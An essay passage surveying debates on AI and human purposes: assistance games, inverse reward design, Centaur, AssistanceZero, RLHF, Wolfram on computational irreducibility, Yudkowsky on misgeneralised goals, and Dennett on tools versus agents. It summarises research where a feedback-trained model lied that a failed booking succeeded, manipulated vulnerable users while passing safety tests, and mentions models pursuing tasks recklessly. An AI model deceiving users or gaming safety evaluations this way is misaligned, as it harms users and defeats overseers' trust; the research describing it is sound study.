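Psychologists can run experiments as well as observe. They might find that the diner orders salad when she chooses a day ahead and cake when she chooses at the table. That would help, but somebody would still have to decide which choice shows what she really wants. The assistant could ask her. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework her answer is just more behaviour, but most of us would give it extra weight, and I would want a machine to do the same.

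### People in the definition of the task

Griffiths writes about a machine that watches people, and Dragan, in *Putting the Human into the AI Equation*, about one that has to move among them. Dragan teaches at Berkeley and, according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, is head of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

Dragan's essay starts with how engineers define a robot's task, using states, actions and rewards. For a delivery robot, the states are locations, the actions are movements, and the reward is high for arriving, with a small penalty for each move. This definition works for vacuuming an empty room, but it leaves out people. She argues that it must include them, because the robot has to coordinate with the people around it and its reward should depend on what people want.

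Engineers had usually treated people as moving obstacles. Clark (2017), in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, quotes Dragan's complaint that self-driving cars handled pedestrians like rolling balls and plastic bags. Unlike those objects, pedestrians may change their plans when they see a car coming.

In a talk that Inman (2017) reported, Dragan gave the example of a self-driving car merging on a highway. If the car prepares for the worst thing every driver might do, it never finds a safe gap. If it predicts what the drivers will do and fits in around them, it still drives too cautiously, because it ignores how they will react to it. Dragan wants the car to predict how the drivers would respond to each move it could make, and then choose the move with the best result.

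Suppose the car gains 5 points by merging and 0 by waiting. If it edges in, the driver behind can brake and lose 1 point, or carry on, crash and lose 100. A rational driver brakes, so the car should go. But suppose one driver in fifty is looking at a phone, and the car loses 1,000 points in a crash. The expected value of edging in is now 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15.1. The car should first move over slightly and see whether the driver slows down.

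A robot's wrong assumptions about people are especially harmful when it depends on their cooperation. A chess program designed for a perfect opponent benefits when the opponent blunders, but a self-driving car may crash if it is designed for drivers who never make mistakes.

People also need to predict the robot, so Dragan wants the robot's state to include what the people nearby believe about it. The robot can then choose movements that inform them. For example, a robot carrying something heavy might exaggerate its effort so that people give it more room.

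### Treating instructions as evidence

People also enter the definition because they specify the reward. In Dragan's example, a vacuuming robot rewarded for sucking up dust dumps the dust out so that it can suck it up again. She proposes that the robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as a clue to what the designer wanted.

The game between Harriet and Robby in Russell's chapter is an example of what Dragan, Russell and two colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. Filan (2021) interviewed one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, about what researchers now call assistance games. The person and the robot both try to maximise the same expected total,

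E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. As with Harriet, only the person knows θ. A robot that simply copied the reward function of someone who drinks coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game it makes coffee for her, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

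Dragan and her colleagues applied the same approach to written reward functions in 2017, under the name inverse reward design. Suppose Alice writes a reward function that doesn't mention lava for a robot called Rob, and tests it only on ground without lava. Rob infers what she might have wanted from the fact that this function satisfied her in those tests. She could have written the same function whether she hates lava or doesn't care about it. Suppose Rob treats the two as equally likely, and later finds a shortcut across lava that saves 5 points but loses 100 if she hates lava. The shortcut is worth 5 − 50 = −45 points on average, so Rob goes around the lava.

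The method works only if Rob can represent lava as something Alice might care about. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2022), which Dragan co-wrote, therefore involves the designer again. Designers normally write a reward function, find a case where it fails, and revise it. The robot in this paper expects such revisions and tries to speed them up.

### Ten million choices

Griffiths got something like the model of behaviour he had asked for, though not from a theory of limited thinking. In *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on the records of 160 psychological experiments. The records covered 60,092 people and more than ten million choices, and were written out in ordinary language. The training adjusted a set of added weights equal to only 0.15% of the original model's, and took about five days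 on one chip.

The team tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. On average, it gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. These are geometric means calculated from the published scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on a three-option game after training on data that included similar two-option games, giving people's choices a probability of about 66%, compared with 38% for the psychological model.

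Centaur's predictions are impressive, but predicting behaviour is different from explaining it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's success makes it a theory of how people think. The instructions in these experiments also usually give participants a goal, such as winning points, whereas an assistant has to discover the goal. Even with a perfect Centaur, the assistant would be like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who can predict everything the diner will do but still doesn't know whether to hide the cake.

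### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Dragan and Russell co-wrote, tested her proposal more directly. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. In this one, set in a version of the building game Minecraft, a person has the plan of a house and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

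Standard reinforcement learning failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its network predicts the finished house, another predicts the person's next action, and a search program like AlphaGo's uses both predictions to plan.

The team also needed a model of the person, so it compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. The comparison is the best evidence here for Griffiths's argument. Two of the models assumed that people build almost optimally. The better one typically gave people's real actions a probability of about one in a thousand, and it finished 97% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. A model that imitated the recordings gave the real actions a probability of about 15%, but its small errors accumulated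 and it finished only 17%. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted actions nearly as well as the imitation model and built at about the human rate.

With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

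A Minecraft house is a simple goal, because the plan is complete before the game starts and the player never regrets it. The experiment shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, but it doesn't address problems like the diner's.

### Training on approval

Companies meanwhile trained language models in a different way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a score r to each answer so that

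P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the rule from the cake example, applied to answers instead of dishes. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The program infers the reward function from human choices, so nobody has to write it by hand, as Griffiths and Dragan wanted.

But the formula doesn't account for temptation. If raters prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the program treats flattery as what they want. The method also uses people as a source of scores, whereas an assistance game treats them as partners whose goals the machine is still uncertain about. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives a model little incentive to ask what the user meant, and some incentive to deceive the people who rate it.

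In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan, tested how bad this could get. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

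In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognise them from hints that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged those users' habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong. Adding safety training barely changed the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led it to manipulate people more subtly.

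The users were simulated, and the team designed some of them to be easy to exploit, so the results don't measure how often this happens to real people. They do show what a program can learn when it treats approval as what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own wants. A program can apply that definition only if it can already tell those wants from a thumbs-up.

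Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games instead. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and a separate judge would check whether the assistant had completed the task. A coding assistant, for example, would have to pass tests that the user never sees, so it would gain nothing by persuading the user that broken code works.

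## Can machines have purposes of their own, and should they?

Griffiths and Dragan assume that the purposes belong to people and the machine has to discover them. Stephen Wolfram thinks it could hardly be otherwise. His chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Civilization*, grew out of an earlier conversation with Edge, *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016), in which he described technology as a way of getting machines to carry out human goals automatically. A forklift moves crates only because somebody wants them moved. Daniel Dennett accepts that machines could one day have purposes of their own, but argues that we should not build such machines.

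### A mind like the weather's

Wolfram says that the weather has a mind of its own, and he means it fairly literally, though his children tease him for it. A brain takes in signals, computes and acts, and he counts a cloud's response to the temperature around it as computation too. His experiments with very simple programs persuaded him, contrary to his expectations, that the brain's computations are not far more sophisticated than the cloud's. He calls the result the principle of computational equivalence, which holds roughly that any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's.

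If this is right, intelligence does not set us apart from clouds. Wolfram says our history sets us apart, meaning our particular biology, psychology and culture, and that our purposes come from this history. He imagines a box containing a trillion uploaded human minds, next to a rock. Electrons do complicated things in both, but the activity in the box comes from the history of civilisation and the activity in the rock from geology.

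### Rule 30

The simple programs that impressed Wolfram most are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the one he numbered rule 30, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. A single black cell produces these rows, with white cells all around:

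```
          1
         111
        11001
       1101111
      110010001
     11011110111
```

The middle cell of the third row, for example, has three black cells above it, so it becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues to look random for as long as anyone has run the rule.

Some rules have shortcuts. If a cell turns black whenever it or a neighbour is black, each row is two cells wider than the last and entirely black, so the row a million steps down has 2,000,001 black cells. Nobody has to work out the rows in between. Wolfram thinks rule 30 has no such shortcut, and that the only way to find out what it does after a million steps is to run it for a million steps. He calls this computational irreducibility.

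Wolfram thinks irreducibility is bad for science, which depends on shortcuts, but good for us, because there would be little point in living through history if a clever enough machine could jump to the end. Wolfram (2019) later argued in *Mining the Computational Universe* that no short list of laws like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could govern a capable machine, because some consequences would appear only when the machine ran.

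Mathematicians have proved parts of this. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can run any program, and that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, proved that another cellular automaton, rule 110, can also run any program. But when Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 for answers to basic questions about rule 30, nobody had proved that its middle column lacks a shortcut. The principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture, and it is imprecise because "not obviously simple" has no exact definition. Wolfram says only that it gains "progressive evidence" from one system after another.

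Even if the conjecture is true, we learn less about intelligence from it than Wolfram suggests. A system that can run any program still needs the right starting state to run a particular one, and perhaps an enormous amount of time, so a thunderstorm that could in principle play chess doesn't actually do so.

### Does a falling rock have a goal?

In an interview in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2017) said that we can describe a falling rock as obeying a law of motion or as achieving the "goal" of having less potential energy. We can describe machines and brains in both ways, and we talk about goals when that is simpler than describing the rules. When Wolfram made the same point in 2019, Griffiths replied that we like to think other people have purposes, but that mostly they have mechanisms.

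This is hard to reconcile with Wolfram's claim that an AI on its own has no goal. If we choose the simpler description, then a chess program has the goal of checkmate, because we can predict its moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by using any description of its circuits that a person could follow. Dennett had argued this for decades, under the name "the intentional stance".

Wolfram also does not address a difference between the rock and the chess program. A rock rolling towards a valley stops in the first hollow it reaches. The chess program changes its moves when the opponent blocks its plan, much as a hiker heading for the same valley would climb out of the hollow and go on. People who worry about AI worry about this ability to get round obstacles, which a machine can have whether or not we call its target a purpose.

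Language models also make Wolfram's appeal to history less convincing. A language model has no childhood, but it is trained on the written records of the civilisation that he says our purposes come from. He hoped to train an AI on 25 years of his own email so that it could answer for him. Such a system would have inherited much of his history, and it would be odd to insist that it had inherited none of his purposes.

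### Telling the machines what we want

Wolfram draws three practical conclusions. The first is that machines can automate carrying out a goal but not choosing it. He says this is true "almost by definition", but that shows only that no machine can settle what *we* want without reference to us, not that a machine can't want something else.

The second is that we need a precise language for stating our goals. When Wolfram wrote programming exercises for a book, the easy ones were simple to describe in English, but his descriptions of the harder ones began to read like patents. He therefore expects people to write contracts, and eventually instructions for AIs, in a computer language that people can also read. He has spent his career selling such a language, which gives him a stake in this view but doesn't make it wrong.

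Nicholas Carr, who writes about how technology affects its users, replied in *Will we compile?* on his blog, Rough Type. He agrees that computers can't choose our goals, but doubts that this matters much if we can state only the goals that a machine's language can express. People who must express every wish in code may give up the wishes that code can't express.

The physicist Frank Wilczek raised a simpler objection in 2019, that you could just talk to a sophisticated AI and tell it what to do. He was mostly right. People now direct AI systems in ordinary language, and the systems write the code. Wolfram did expect that AIs would need something like a constitution, with all the messiness of human law, and AI companies now publish long documents, written in English, about how their models should behave.

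A precise language would not determine whose goals the machine should follow, either. Wolfram imagined 100 million people each writing a computational essay about the world they want, for an AI to turn into policy. David Chalmers pointed out that majority views can contradict each other. Suppose three citizens consider whether the city should house everyone, whether doing so would require building on the park, and whether to build on the park. Ann says yes to all three. Bob wants to house everyone but opposes building on the park because he thinks it isn't needed. Cat thinks housing everyone would require building on the park, but she opposes both the housing and the building. Two of the three want to house everyone, two think this requires building on the park, and two want to leave the park alone. The AI would have no consistent majority view to follow, even though each citizen's views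 are consistent.

Wolfram's third conclusion is that people will hand over control to AIs by taking their good advice. He once followed his satnav onto a pier in Boston Harbor. He expects AIs to suggest what to order and what to talk about at dinner, and most people to follow these suggestions because they will be better than their own ideas. If he is right, people may still nominally choose their own goals but in practice adopt the ones AIs suggest.

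### Ends that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated Wolfram for more than four hours in November 2024. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), his main argument was that advanced systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. MIRI (2025) notes that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

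The argument is that engineers choose how a network is scored in training, but nothing in the process writes their goal into it. Training may therefore produce a system that pursues something else, as long as doing so scored well. Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. It gave them a taste for sugar and sex, which used to help them do that, but people now use sweeteners and contraception.

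Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a small version of this in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right instead of going for the coin as its designers had wanted.

The coin stays uncollected even if, as Wolfram can reply, "wanting to go right" is just our description of some numerical weights. His own principle also counts against him, because if nobody can foresee what a complicated program will do without running it, nobody can be sure that it will carry out only the goal they gave it. Hillis makes a related point in his chapter, where he argues that corporations and nation states have emergent goals that don't always match the interests of the people who created them.

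None of this shows that the goals will be lethal, which Yudkowsky also needs to show. Near the end of their discussion, Wolfram asked him to firm up his rough calculations because the two did not share the same intuitions. One exasperated listener wrote in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that Yudkowsky had been trying to do that for three hours.

Evidence from real systems is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly during cybersecurity tests. People had set the goals, as Wolfram would expect, but had not asked the models to pursue them recklessly.

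### Dennett's tools

Dennett also worried that satnavs would make people lose the ability to read a map, just as most have forgotten how to find a square root by hand. He thought a society could become fragile in this way long before anyone built a superintelligence. His essay for the book, "What Can We Do?", which Wired adapted as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), discusses Wiener's remark that the machines are "helpless by themselves" but dangerous in the hands of people who want to control others. Dennett wants to keep them helpless, which for him means never letting them become agents that can respond to reasons.

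Dennett has no doubt that conscious machines are possible, since he thinks we are "robots made of robots made of robots". But he sees no need to build them, because there are plenty of conscious agents already, and a tool has no rights or feelings for an inept user to hurt. He would like AI systems to be more like oracles, without a conscience or a fear of death. Their answers would be mostly true, but some would be false.

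### Could a robot sign a contract?

Dennett once asked his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than its owner's. It would have to deserve the legal status of a responsible adult. He thinks the robot, like Superman, would fail because it is too hard to hurt.

Dennett argues that a promise is credible only if the promiser would lose something by breaking it. If a builder could gain $10,000 by cheating and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to be worse for him than losing $20,000. A year in prison probably is. An AI could be imprisoned without minding, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software. Engineers could give it a longing to travel so that prison would hurt, but a cunning AI might find a way to switch the longing off. Dennett concludes that no available penalty would make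 an AI's promise credible. He adds that people would change too if they had weekly backups, since someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be restored on Sunday from Friday's copy.

Dennett is right that prison and death are poor threats against software, but he doesn't show that they are the only threats. Nobody can imprison a company, yet companies can sign contracts because a court can take their money. An AI with goals would also have something to lose, since it couldn't pursue them while it existed only as a stored backup. Russell's robot, for example, couldn't fetch the coffee in that state. The attachment to a goal that makes an agent dangerous therefore also makes it possible to deter. Copying does cause a difficulty, though, because one copy might sign the contract and another might move the money, and a court would have to decide which of them had broken the promise.

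The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reverse Dennett's argument. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving AIs that have goals of their own the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Their proposal is for a future in which humans and powerful AIs each have reason to strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade adds 2 to what each gets from mutual peace, then peace gives each side 5, while a surprise attack still gives 4. A side that expects peace now does better by keeping it, though a side that expects an attack should still attack.

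Their proposal gives the AI property it could lose, which Dennett's robot lacked. But the proposal works only while people have something worth buying and the courts can enforce a judgment against a very capable machine. Dennett would add that not making artificial agents is the best way to avoid a standoff with them.

### Who will settle for a tool?

Chalmers thought this a beautiful vision but doubted it was realistic. At the 2019 debate that Brockman moderated, he took Dennett's model to be a map program that shows the route and leaves the driving to you. Tesla had already added a button that let the car drive itself along the route on highways. Chalmers expected the same to happen with weapons and on the stock market, where a person who has to approve each step will be too slow. Dennett granted that this was a real problem and said that if market pressure made autonomous AI inevitable,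 "then we're in for a very bad future indeed."

Russell sent in a question that exposed a gap in Dennett's position. He asked whether there was a middle ground between conscious beings and tools, such as a program with explicit goals in the real world but no consciousness. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious, but then talked mainly about what consciousness requires. Such programs were the ones that worried Chalmers, who said that a machine's goals and its power to achieve them are enough to raise safety concerns.

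AI agents have since filled the middle ground, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. If you tell a coding agent that its change will break the payments page, it will usually rewrite the change, so at least outwardly it responds to reasons. Dennett might have answered that it was only extracting patterns from human text, as he said of the AI of 2019, but his line between tools and agents has become much harder to draw.

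In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch raises a different objection to treating AI as a tool. He argues that a truly general intelligence must be able to reject the ideas and goals people give it, because creating new knowledge depends on that freedom. He concludes that it would be a person, and that making it obey would be slavery, which is wrong and likely to end in revolt. If Deutsch is right, Dennett can't have a machine that is both fully creative and safely helpless. The evidence so far favours Dennett, since AI systems that do as they are told have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Deutsch could reply that people still chose most of the problems.

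### Counterfeit people

Dennett blamed the Turing test for part of the trouble, because it rewards programs for fooling a judge. He had seen how easily people are fooled when he worked on Cog, a robot at MIT. A teaching assistant he brought along shook its hand and screamed "It's alive!" The arm was clamped to a bench and wasn't attached to the robot, but it moved more smoothly than she had expected.

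Dennett's first remedy is to treat humanlike touches as false advertising, and to hold legally responsible anyone who encourages people to trust a system too much. He would also license the operators of powerful AI systems, as we license pharmacists and crane operators, and require them to post a bond. Insurers would then press the makers to find and reveal the flaws in their products. To get a licence, an operator would have to pass an inverted Turing test, which tests the judge's ability to spot the system's gaps and weaknesses. Dennett admitted that this skill is ugly, since it means learning to resist treating an apparent person as a person.

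Licensing could work for a hospital's diagnostic system. It is hard to see how it could work for chatbots with hundreds of millions of untrained users, or how a licence would stay valid when the makers replace their models every few months.

Dennett, who died in April 2024, took a more severe position in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic. He compared programs that pass for human to counterfeit money and called for laws against making them or passing them on. He wanted companies to watermark their systems' output and to face heavy penalties if they didn't.

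At the 2019 debate, he predicted that elder care would be the big market for artificial companions. Teenagers have taken them up too. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion at least once. Most users know that they are talking to software, so labelling it as such may not be enough. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, an early chatbot he wrote in the 1960s, and she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

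Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require labels. The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. New York requires such reminders for adults too. Both states still let companies give a chatbot a name, a voice and an affectionate manner, the kind of embellishment Dennett wanted to condemn as false advertising.
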